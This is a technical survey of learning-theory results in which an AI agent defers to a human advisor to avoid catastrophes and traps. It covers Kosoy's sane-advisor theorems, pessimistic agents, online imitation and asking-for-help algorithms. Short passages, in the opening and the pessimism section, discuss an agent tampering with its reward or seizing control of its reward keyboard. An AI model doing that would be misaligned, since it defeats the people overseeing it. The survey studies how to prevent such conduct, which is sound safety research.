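The guarantee depends on an advisor who never goes near any state where the agent could tamper with its reward, so one may object that this is little progress. Kosoy agrees that the algorithm deals with corruption by keeping the agent out of such states, but asks whether anyone would want it to explore a state in which a scrambled human brain gives out high rewards. That answer is reasonable if corruption is all or nothing, but people become tired, flattered or dependent by degrees, and a real advisor will avoid most of this but not all of it.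 Kosoy accepts that the model is extremely simplified in this respect and expects a better one to allow a low rate of corruption.

### Does the result cover only ergodic environments?

In a comment on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Michael Cohen questioned whether the result dealt with traps at all, writing that it seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs. He pointed to a step in a proof where Kosoy assumes, without loss of generality, that every state is reachable from the starting state and discards any that aren't. Cohen noted that this might leave only one state.

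A state is reachable from the start if some sequence of actions can lead there. Ergodicity also requires that every state be reachable from every other. In the three-action example, the agent can reach both s2 and the trap from s1, so Kosoy's step discards nothing. No action leads out of the trap, so the environment isn't ergodic, but the theorem still covers it.

Discarding unreachable states is harmless because the agent can never visit them. If only the starting state is left, every action there leads back to it. This step is part of the proof about corrupt states, and the main theorem doesn't use it.

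An agent that takes only safe actions can still leave a part of the environment for good, so it would also be wrong to object, more narrowly, that such an agent stays within an ergodic part. Suppose a one-way door leads from one room to another, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever in both rooms. An action is safe if it preserves long-run value on average, so going through the door is safe even though the agent can never return.

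Cohen also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to the episodic setting. The remark was too strong. The abstract of the later paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reprinted in *New paper* (2019), also mentions bounds that assume an environment without traps.

### Comparing the advisor with a reference policy

Kosoy's next step was to replace the optimal policy with some other policy π, called the reference policy. It takes one definite action π(s) in each state. An advisor's policy υ is ε-sane relative to π if, in every state s,

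(i) for every action a in supp υ(s), the limit of Q^π(s, a) as γ → 1 is at least the limit of V^π(s), and

(ii) υ(π(s) | s) > ε.

Here V^π and Q^π are the values for an agent that follows π from then on. The advisor can take an action only if taking it and then following π is at least as good, in the long run, as following π straight away. The advisor must also have a probability above ε of taking the action π would take.

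Suppose an agent gets a reward of ½ per step by playing action a. Action d would take it to a place where it gets 1 per step forever, and action e would take it to a place where it gets ½ per step forever, with no way back. An advisor that plays a and e, but never d, fails both of the original conditions, because e permanently gives up the chance of getting 1 per step and the advisor never takes the best action. But if the reference policy is to play a in every state, the same advisor is sane relative to that policy.

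The agent's regret relative to π is of order (t̄/H)^(1/4), where t̄ bounds how fast the reference policy's value can change with the discount factor. In the example, this guarantees the agent a reward of nearly ½ per step. The agent may never find out about d, so the weaker assumption about the advisor leads to a lower standard for the agent.

Each hypothesis on the agent's list comes with its own reference policy, so the agent doesn't have to discover one. It plans to follow the one for the hypothesis it has drawn. Whoever sets up the agent must therefore choose a reference policy for every environment the agent considers possible.

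### Catastrophes that the advisor can't prevent

Even a locally sane advisor has to act almost perfectly in one kind of emergency. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of melting down on every step until someone shuts it off. Wasting a step loses a thousandth of all future value, and this share doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, so wasting a step is no longer safe under the definition. A sane advisor would have to head for the off switch immediately, and people would then have little need for the agent.

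To cover such cases, Kosoy divides the states into three groups: dangerous states, where a catastrophe may be about to happen; safe states, where it no longer threatens; and corrupt states, defined as before. The advisor has to be sane in the ordinary long-run sense only in safe states. In dangerous states, it is allowed to lose long-run value at a limited rate δ.

The definition uses cleaned-up copies of the environment and the advisor that differ from the originals only in dangerous states. On each step in those states, each original behaves like its copy with probability 1−δ and arbitrarily with probability δ. The advisor is locally (ε,δ)-sane for a given discount factor if there are such copies and a policy π\* that together meet the following conditions.

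1. π\* is optimal in the real environment. In the cleaned-up one, it never enters a corrupt state, eventually reaches a safe state with probability 1, and then stays in safe states.
2. The cleaned-up advisor never enters a corrupt state and never leaves the safe states once it is there.
3. The cleaned-up advisor takes only actions that lose no long-run value if π\* takes over afterwards. Kosoy computes this value with a modified reward, which is 0 outside the safe states and at least ½ inside them.
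4. In every state that isn't corrupt, the cleaned-up advisor takes the action of π\* with probability above ε.

This uses the relative version of sanity, with π\* as the reference policy. The expected number of steps that π\* needs to reach a safe state is the mitigation time τ. If the list of hypotheses, ε and the safe part of each environment stay fixed, the agent's normalised regret is at most of the order of

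max(δH, 1) · (τ/H)^(1/4) + τδ.

The last term is roughly the risk that even the optimal policy takes, since it spends τ steps in danger. The first term is larger than the earlier bound by a factor of δH. If the agent loses a share ρ of the reward compared with π\*, it may have spent about ρH extra steps in danger. Each extra step carries a risk of δ, so the chance of a catastrophe during them is about δHρ.

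In the cases Kosoy finds most interesting, the average time between catastrophes and the mitigation time are both much shorter than the horizon. The bound then simplifies to the order of δ · τ^(1/4) · H^(3/4). With a horizon of 10^12 steps, a mitigation time of 16 steps and a leak of 10^(−11), one would expect about ten catastrophes if the danger lasted for the whole horizon. The bound is 0.02 times a constant that doesn't depend on these three numbers. But if δ stays fixed while the horizon grows, the bound soon exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

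Kosoy's example works like a combination lock. The correct code has n binary digits, and the agent starts with none entered. Its three actions are 0 and 1, which each add a digit, and \*, which deletes the last one. Each of these steps has a probability δ of causing the catastrophe. Once n digits are in place, pressing 0 or 1 again submits the code. The correct code ends the danger permanently, and a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The reward is 1 per step until the catastrophe and 0 forever after it.

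The advisor does not know how to build the code, so it presses each of the three keys with probability 1/3 while fewer than n digits are in place. But it can tell whether a finished code is correct. If the code is correct, the advisor submits it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit. If the code is wrong, the advisor submits it with probability only δ and otherwise deletes a digit.

Kosoy lets δ shrink like n^(−5) and 1−γ shrink like n^(−6), so the horizon grows like n⁶. The optimal policy types the code in n steps, and its risk is of order n · n^(−5) = n^(−4). The theorem bounds the agent's regret by the order of

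n^(−5) · n^(1/4) · (n⁶)^(3/4) = n^(−1/4).

The agent's chance of a catastrophe is at most of the same order, so it tends to zero. An advisor acting alone needs on the order of 2^n steps to find the correct code by chance, but the catastrophe typically occurs within about n⁵ steps, so the advisor's chance of failure tends to 1.

For n = 40 there are about 1.1×10^12 possible codes, and δ is about one in a hundred million. The advisor can expect to try at most a hundred million codes before the catastrophe, so it has less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding the correct one. The optimal policy fails about four times in ten million. For the agent, the theorem gives a bound of 0.4 times an unknown constant, so we can't tell whether the bound is informative.

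The agent can do much better with a simple strategy. Suppose its list contains ten codes and ε is 0.1. The agent types a code, delegates once, and moves on to the next code if the advisor deletes a digit. Going through the list takes at most 800 steps and succeeds with probability 0.1, so the agent needs about 8,000 steps on average. Its risk of a catastrophe is then below one in ten thousand. As in the basic theorem, the bound shows that the risk vanishes but greatly overstates its size.

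The agent succeeds where the advisor fails because its list narrows the 2^n possible codes to ten. If every possible code were on the list, the agent would learn almost nothing about the others from the advisor's behaviour at one wrong code, and would need about as many steps as the advisor. The agent proposes a plan, and the advisor recognises whether it is good. Kosoy compares this to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's idea of an approval-directed agent, which does what it expects its overseer to approve of.

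This weakens the condition, since judging a plan is often easier than finding one. But the advisor in the example still has to be extremely good at judging. It can fail to approve the correct code nine times out of ten, but must approve a wrong one no more than about once in n⁵ times.

In safe states, the advisor must still avoid every loss of long-run value. Kosoy considers this "reasonably realistic". It means that the agent can bring the world into a condition that the advisor would endorse and in which no catastrophe remains that only the agent could prevent. For example, the agent might build successors to look after the world and then destroy itself. Its actions would then have no effect, so any advice about them would be safe. The theorem assumes that the world allows the agent to reach such a condition.

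### Why sane advice can come too late

So far, all the theorems about sane advisors concern finite MDPs. Kosoy believes they extend to many other environments, including finite ones where the agent can't see the full state, but has shown that they can't extend to every environment.

The actions in the counterexample are a, b and commit. The agent gets no reward until it first commits. If it does so at step τ, it can get rewards only from then until step 2τ. In environment E_a, the probability of a reward on each of those steps is the fraction of the first τ steps on which the agent played a. In environment E_b, it is the fraction on which the agent played b. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

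In E_a, the best policy is to play a for a while and then commit. Waiting longer lengthens the rewarded period, but discounting reduces its value. The best step τ at which to commit satisfies γ^τ = ½. For γ = 0.99, that is step 69, and the optimal policy earns a discounted total of about 25. The same holds in E_b with b in place of a.

In each environment, the advisor knows exactly when to commit. Whenever the optimal policy would play a or b, the advisor picks one of the two with equal probability. One wrong choice lowers the chance of reward by 1/τ on each of about τ later steps, so the agent loses about one reward in expectation. Like the loss from a wasted step in an MDP, this is tiny compared with the total reward over a long task. The advisor never does anything ruinous and takes the best action at least half the time, so it is sane by any natural extension of the definition.

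An agent that asks for advice sees only coin tosses. The advisor tosses the same coin in both environments, and no rewards distinguish them. The advisor also doesn't reveal which environment the agent is in by committing early, because having played too little of the right action is a reason to wait longer and improve the fraction, never to commit sooner. So for the first 69 steps, the two environments and their advisors look identical unless the agent itself commits, after which it can no longer change the fraction.

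If the agent plays a for all 69 steps, it earns the full 25 in E_a. In E_b, it has made no progress by step 69, and even if it then learned which environment it was in and switched to b, it could earn only about 9. Playing b first reverses these numbers, and any mixture of the two averages at most about 17 over the two environments. The agent therefore loses nearly a third of the available reward in at least one of them. The point at which it must commit comes later in proportion to the horizon, so a longer task doesn't reduce this share, and the agent's regret is linear in the horizon.

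In a finite MDP, an agent can follow a hypothesis for a while, compare the rewards with what it expected and correct itself. In the counterexample, however, the first informative reward arrives only after more than two thirds of a horizon. The environment's state must also record how often the agent has played a and b, so the number of states grows with the horizon.

To repair this, Kosoy suggests forbidding the advisor from incurring losses that are small but far away in time. The advisor would then have to prefer a to b in E_a, and the agent could learn something from its choices before it was too late. But such a condition "might prove too stringent". A person would have to get right many minor decisions whose consequences appear only much later, which is close to what sanity was meant to avoid.

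The stricter condition from the inverse setting does cover this case. A β-rational advisor must favour the better action at least slightly, and over a long enough horizon the agent can detect this preference by delegating many times before it commits. When consequences are this slow, the agent needs some guidance about which action is best, not just which are safe.

Kosoy also sees hope in agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment and leave the rest to an arbitrary opponent. Restrictions on these incomplete hypotheses might be acceptable where further restrictions on the advisor are not.

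In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy describes the general method as making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, solving the problem, and then relaxing the assumptions. Kosoy ranks the inverse setting as the most demanding, followed by the sane advisor, and calls the assumptions of another proposal, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, "weaker still". Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, presents another protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which aims to have an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

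## The view that the advisor sets the standard to match

The theorems about sane advisors compare the agent with an optimal policy, so they require the advisor to act optimally sometimes. If the agent is instead compared with the advisor, regret is the reward the advisor would have earned minus the reward the agent earns, and the advisor never has to take the best action. This standard is lower, because an agent that only matches a mediocre advisor has no regret, and if the advisor enters a trap, the agent may enter it too.

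Since an agent that always delegates has no regret by this measure, the difficulty lies in deciding when it can safely stop asking.

### Planning against the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that prepares for the worst case it considers plausible. The agent starts with a countable, possibly infinite list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history. The list can include models of worlds that have traps, change over time or never repeat a state. The agent gives each model a positive prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

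A number β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. That lowest value is the pessimistic value.

Suppose a familiar action earns ½ per step. According to a model with probability 0.9, an untried action would earn 1 per step forever. According to another, with probability 0.08, it would earn nothing forever. If β is 0.95, the agent considers both models, so the untried action is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent keeps to the familiar one. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and tries the new action at once, despite the 8% chance of ruin.

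A pessimistic agent avoids exploring, so the advisor has to explore instead. The agent keeps a second countable list, which contains possible advisor policies. At each step, it samples one world-model and one advisor policy from its current beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world-model. It delegates to the advisor if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

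In the example, suppose the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to the advisor always taking the untried action. With probability 0.9 × 0.5, the agent draws the favourable world and this advisor, who would earn 1 per step, compared with a pessimistic value of ½. The margin is below this difference of ½ a quarter of the time, so the agent delegates with a probability of about 11%. If the advisor takes the untried action and earns 1, the agent can discard the disastrous model and act alone. If the advisor keeps choosing the familiar action, the agent stops believing that the advisor knows something better and delegates less often.

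Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the advisor's and the probability of delegating tends to zero. They give no rate for either result and say they know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general.

The comparison also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so Plaut and colleagues group the result with others that ignore the lasting effects of past mistakes. Protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

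### Events without precedent

That theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened, such as the agent wiping a hospital's records. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause the event's first occurrence. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a computer must be able to recognise it from the history, within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's class of world-models.

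The proof uses a doomsday version of the true world, which is identical to it until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the agent's belief in the doomsday version relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doomsday version always remains among the models the agent plans against. Causing the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or delegates. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, which ensures that the agent delegates because every option looks worthless only a finite number of times.

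The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the doomsday version. If w is one in 100,000, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first watch the advisor for a long time, which would raise its belief in the true world. But this wouldn't change the ratio of the doomsday version's probability to the true model's. If that ratio starts at one to a thousand, the agent never gives the doomsday version a probability above about one in a thousand before the event, and β must still be at least 0.99999.

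The theorem allows the advisor to cause the event. If the advisor does so and rewards continue, the agent learns that the doomsday version is false and may cause the event again. The result therefore protects people only from catastrophes that the advisor avoids. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the advisor would never take. Kosoy's safety condition also depends on what the advisor never does, but it forbids every loss of long-run value, whereas here the advisor has to avoid only the catastrophes that matter to people.

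A very pessimistic agent is reluctant to cause any unprecedented event before the advisor does, even a good one. It is as reluctant to be the first to cure a disease as to be the first to cause an epidemic.

Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. An agent might have one model in which its reward is whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard, and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. Taking over the keyboard earns high reward in the first model and low reward in the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both would leave the keyboard alone. They say this argument is informal and doesn't settle the matter.

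### Asking when models of the advisor disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) leaves out reward and planning. The agent tries only to choose actions with the same probabilities as the advisor, so it needs models of the advisor but not of the environment. The advisor's policy can be stochastic and can depend on the entire history. This covers an advisor who learns or gets tired, whom Kosoy's theorem excludes, as long as one of the agent's models describes how the advisor changes.

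The agent considers a model plausible if the model's posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action, and delegates with the remaining probability.

For example, suppose one plausible model predicts that the advisor goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while another gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and delegates with probability 0.2. It delegates only when the plausible models disagree about the advisor, and each delegation helps to resolve the disagreement.

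Let θ be the probability of delegating at a given step, |A| the number of actions and w the prior probability of the correct model of the advisor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, however long the agent runs, is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because this sum is finite, θ has to shrink, although the agent may still ask infinitely often. The correct model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. To make this probability high, someone setting up the agent must choose α well below w without knowing w, and a smaller α makes the bound on delegation much larger.

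The method was tested on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the advisor says yes with probability ⅓, ⅔ or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible advisors. A client quits after finding strong evidence that the answers are being chosen with the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent delegated to the advisor about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the agent delegated roughly 4% of recommendations. With the α used in the test, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative for a run of this length.

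### How much likelier a bad event becomes

Copying each action closely isn't enough to prevent disaster, because small differences can add up. Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any event under the agent in terms of its probability when the advisor chooses every action. The bound requires the environment and the advisor to respond to an action in the same way whether the agent or the advisor chose it.

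While the correct model is plausible, the agent takes an action by itself with at most the advisor's probability. Delegation adds at most θ times the advisor's probability. In any single step, an action is therefore at most 1+θ times as likely as under the advisor. In the example above, if the first model is correct, the agent goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the advisor's 0.3.

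These factors multiply over time. Since θ is at most 1, an event that takes ten steps can become at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Over longer periods, the bound on θ³ implies that the expected sum of the θs over t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3). The factor per step therefore tends to 1, but the product can still become very large.

The resulting theorem guarantees that an event becomes arbitrarily unlikely under the agent if it is unlikely enough under the advisor, but the guarantee is very weak. Suppose there are two actions, w is 1% and α is one in 10,000. Over 1,000 steps, the formula gives a probability below 1% only if the event's probability under the advisor has about 34 million zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee is much stronger if the advisor would never cause the event. The agent can then cause it only after the correct model has stopped being plausible,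 which happens with probability at most α/w, or 1% here.

Cohen and colleagues say that needing a correct model on the list is a main weakness, and they concede that no computer model will match a real person exactly. They suggest that an approximate model might be enough if it also gives bad events a low probability, but they don't prove this.

### Why survival chances multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell don't require the learner to have a prior over models of the advisor or the world. The learner receives an input at each of T steps and chooses an action. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before.

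Adding these payoffs would be misleading. An agent with a payoff of 0.99 in each of 500 rounds has a total of 495 out of 500, which looks excellent, but its chance of surviving all the rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of surviving 500 rounds, it needs a payoff of about 0.99998 in each.

Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the payoffs, which gives the overall chance of survival. Regret is the advisor's product minus the agent's on the same inputs. They require the expected regret to tend to zero as T grows. Ordinary sublinear regret isn't enough, because it limits only the average loss per step, and one catastrophe in a million steps barely changes that average.

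The agent never sees a payoff, because in practice one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking what the advisor would do with the current input, so it needs a way to apply the answer to inputs it hasn't asked about.

Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs and the advisor's policy is π, then taking the action π(x′) instead of π(x) on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, they illustrate this with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one helps with the other. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart.

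The assumption is about the consequences of actions and doesn't require the advisor to take the same action in similar situations. For example, a driver in almost the same position may pass a tree on the left one day and on the right the next, as long as both are safe.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1 if its number of questions grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the advisor survives with certainty while the agent almost certainly doesn't.

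The proof divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, with the most risk in the middle of the section and none at its edges. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so asking about one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose the agent faces a million inputs across 10,000 sections and asks at most 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. It never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and gets about 450,000 inputs wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 mistakes is about 1 in 77,000. The advisor knows the safe action in every section and always survives.

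The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of inputs. With too few sections, the agent could ask about every one, and with as many sections as inputs, local generalization would limit the harm from mistakes enough for the agent to survive. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there is always room between the two. The agent can avoid this result only if it keeps asking about a fixed share of all inputs, or if the advisor's policy has more structure than a series of coin tosses.

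### When the agent can learn the advisor's policy

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the advisor's and is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best deterministic learner, if the learner sees the correct action after each attempt.

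For example, an advisor might brake whenever some danger score exceeds a fixed threshold. The class of all such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the advisor brake at a low score and not at a higher one. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep choosing scores from the shrinking range in which the threshold might still lie. A guarantee for such a class therefore needs a limit on how the opponent chooses inputs. Inputs are σ-smooth if no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution, such as a uniform one. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result for classes with a finite VC dimension when the inputs are σ-smooth, and for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension on any inputs.

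The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the policy class. At random moments, the agent asks the advisor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have chosen a different action. At other times, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. Before acting, it checks the earlier inputs that it asked about because they were unfamiliar and for which the advisor chose that same action. If none of them is close enough to the current input, the agent asks the advisor.

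Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the risk of each one. If the agent takes an action that the advisor chose in a state at most r away, local generalization limits the extra risk to L·r. Hedge alone could still make a few mistakes that are certain to be fatal. An agent that relied only on distance would need to keep the risk per step below 1/T, and covering even a line that finely would take about T questions.

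In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues replace Hedge with any suitable learning method. Suppose each input is a single number, and a learner that always saw the advisor's choice would make ten mistakes. Over a million steps, their agent asks roughly 32,000 questions at random steps and sets the distance limit at 0.001. It sees only about one in 32 of the advisor's choices, so it makes up to about 320 mistakes. It loses at most 0.001·L on each, for a total of 0.32·L. Over 10¹² steps, it makes up to 10,000 mistakes and loses at most one millionth of L on each, for a total of 0.01·L. The agent makes more mistakes in the longer task, but its total loss from them shrinks. The share of steps with a random question also falls, from about 3% to 0.1%.

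For inputs with n dimensions, the regret in the first paper shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), both up to a logarithmic factor. In the 2025 version, the number of questions is lower, of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but the regret shrinks a little more slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+2)).

A learnable class isn't enough without local generalization. If every departure from the advisor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

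The result is also useful only if the advisor is safe. An advisor with a 99% chance of surviving each round has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 rounds, so even an agent that crashes immediately has a regret of just 0.007. The 2025 paper partly fixes this by comparing the logarithms of the two products. This measures how many times more likely the advisor is to survive than the agent, so an agent that crashes immediately does very badly. The method works only if every action has at least some fixed, positive chance of avoiding catastrophe.

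### Earning reward when moves are irreversible

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing its task well, like a car that never leaves the garage. The first paper also compares the agent and the advisor on the same inputs, although the advisor might have steered towards better situations if it had been acting. The paper ends with the question of whether an agent can match an advisor's reward in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets while asking for help less and less often.

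In the 2025 paper, the answer is yes under the same kinds of assumption, and the set of states can be infinite. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the expected total rewards of the advisor and the agent if each ran separately for T steps from the same starting state. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that enters Hell while the advisor reaches Heaven therefore has a regret of T−1.

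Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the agent takes an action that the advisor chose in a similar state, the probabilities of the next states must be close to those under the action the advisor would choose in the current state. The paper then shows that the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the advisor.

The proof splits regret into two parts. State-based regret compares the states the advisor would have reached with those the agent reaches, assuming the advisor acts in both. Action-based regret compares the advisor's action with the agent's in the states the agent reaches.

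The bound on the state-based part relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so its guarantee holds for every payoff that satisfies local generalization, even one chosen after the agent has finished. For any set of states and any later step, one can therefore define the payoff of an action as the chance of being in that set at that step if the advisor acts from then on. The agent's losses on this payoff sum to exactly the difference between the advisor's and the agent's chance of being in the set. This difference is at most R at every step, where R is the bound on total loss from the catastrophe problem.

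If R is 0.01, the agent's chance of being in Hell is never more than one percentage point above the advisor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.01 per step by being in worse states, or 100 over 10,000 steps. Worse actions add at most another R if rewards also satisfy local generalization, and otherwise at most the number of mistakes, which still grows more slowly than T. The total regret is therefore at most of order T·R, which is sublinear because R shrinks as T grows.

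Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension, apart from a logarithm and factors such as L and the complexity of the policy class. Ignoring those factors, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. The paper calls the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and explains that the agent has to cover the whole space with questions because it learns only by asking. It suggests giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts.

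The smoothness condition is also more restrictive in an MDP than it looks. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one next state. If the environment is σ-smooth, the baseline distribution must give each of these states a probability of at least σ, so there can be at most 1/σ of them. A deterministic environment with many states therefore needs a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, which even simple thresholds don't have.

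### What each result assumes

| Work | Advisor | Environment | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy on a countable list; must avoid the catastrophes in question | Any on a countable list; traps possible; rewards above a positive minimum | Priors that include the true world and the true advisor |
| Cohen and colleagues | Any policy on a countable list | Any that treats agent and advisor alike | A prior that includes the true advisor, and a suitable α |
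| Plaut and colleagues, on avoiding catastrophe | One fixed action per input; policy from a learnable class; should be almost always safe | Same inputs for agent and advisor; local generalization | The policy class and a way to measure distance; no prior over worlds |
| Plaut and colleagues, on irreversible dynamics | One fixed action per state; policy from a learnable class | MDP with visible states; traps possible; local generalization for transitions | The same |

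None of these advisors has to act optimally, but the agent always needs to know a set of policies that contains the advisor's. For the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, the advisor must also give the same answer whenever the same state comes up, which rules out a person who sometimes wavers between two options. Their agent needs no model of the world, but it must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

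### Does a mediocre advisor limit the agent?

The main objection to this approach is that matching a mediocre advisor is worth little. In Kosoy's example with ten levers, an agent that imitates the random advisor earns a tenth of the available reward forever. Plaut and colleagues' agents have the same limitation, because they never see a reward that could show them a better action.

Plaut and colleagues point out that their definition of regret allows the advisor to be optimal, and that it then matches the usual definition. For dangerous applications, they argue that people should provide an advisor who is almost always safe, and that without one, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". This addresses safety well, but a very safe advisor can still be slow or wasteful.

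Cohen and Hutter give a more ambitious answer, in which the advisor's performance is a minimum. Their agent may exceed it because it sees rewards and plans with them. They prove that it does so in a small example where the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. In the long run, their agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For a discount factor of 0.99, the proof guarantees heads on only about 50.07% of steps, though the agent could choose heads every time.

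For realistic tasks they offer only an informal argument. An agent with no pessimism would behave almost optimally, which people don't, so a somewhat pessimistic agent should still do better than a human advisor. To judge how much better a 99% pessimistic agent would do, they suggest asking how often people overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what those people have seen, and they hesitantly answer "very often".

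This may be right for a β of 0.99, but the theorem about unprecedented events can require a β of 0.9999999. People overlook fewer patterns that are this certain, so the agent has less to exploit. The doomsday models also keep such an agent from trying most things that have never happened before. It can still outdo its advisor by choosing more consistently among things the advisor has already done, as in the coin example, but it is unlikely to find a new and better way to do the task.

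## The view that an advisor must act well wherever the learner goes

In interactive imitation learning, a learner practises a task over many episodes, and an advisor tells it which action to take in the states it reaches. The learner is usually judged against the advisor's own performance, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues, but their agent gets a single run, whereas this learner starts afresh after every episode. The learner's mistakes take it into states that a competent advisor may never have reached, so the theorems require an advisor that acts well in those states too.

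The main algorithms date from 2010 to 2015. Later work has revised what they require of the advisor and how much the learner gains by asking for advice.

### Why small copying errors add up

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from an advisor, records the advisor doing the task and trains a policy to predict its action in each recorded state. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the trained policy disagrees with the advisor on a fraction ε of the steps in the advisor's own episodes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the policy's total penalty per episode can exceed the advisor's by up to T²ε.

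One factor of T is the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can spoil, since the recordings don't show how to recover from it.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, the largest possible loss. A policy can do this badly. One that always errs on the first step and never again has an average error rate of exactly 1% in the advisor's states, but it loses all 100 steps if that error takes it off the road for good. A policy with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error on every step loses about 37 steps on average.

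Errors can also compound when no single error is fatal. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a program that predicts a sequence, using its previous output as input. By this formula, a program that makes one mistake in a hundred predictions when given correct inputs can make about 29 when it uses its own outputs instead.

### Asking about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an algorithm that doesn't require the learner to see rewards. In the first round, the advisor performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. In each later round, the learner's current policy controls the episodes, and the advisor says which action it would have taken in each state. The learner adds these answers to the data from earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of it. After the last round, it keeps the policy that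 does best in validation.

DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most total reward the learner can lose by taking one wrong action and then letting the advisor act, compared with letting the advisor choose that action too. If a policy runs for T steps and disagrees with the advisor in a share ε of the states that the policy itself visits, its total reward is at most uTε less than the advisor's.

In the proof, the learner controls the first part of an episode and then hands over to the advisor. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the two would choose different actions at that step, and then it adds at most u to the total cost. After T such moves, the learner controls the whole episode. The probabilities of disagreement over the T steps add up to Tε, so the learner's total cost exceeds the advisor's by at most uTε.

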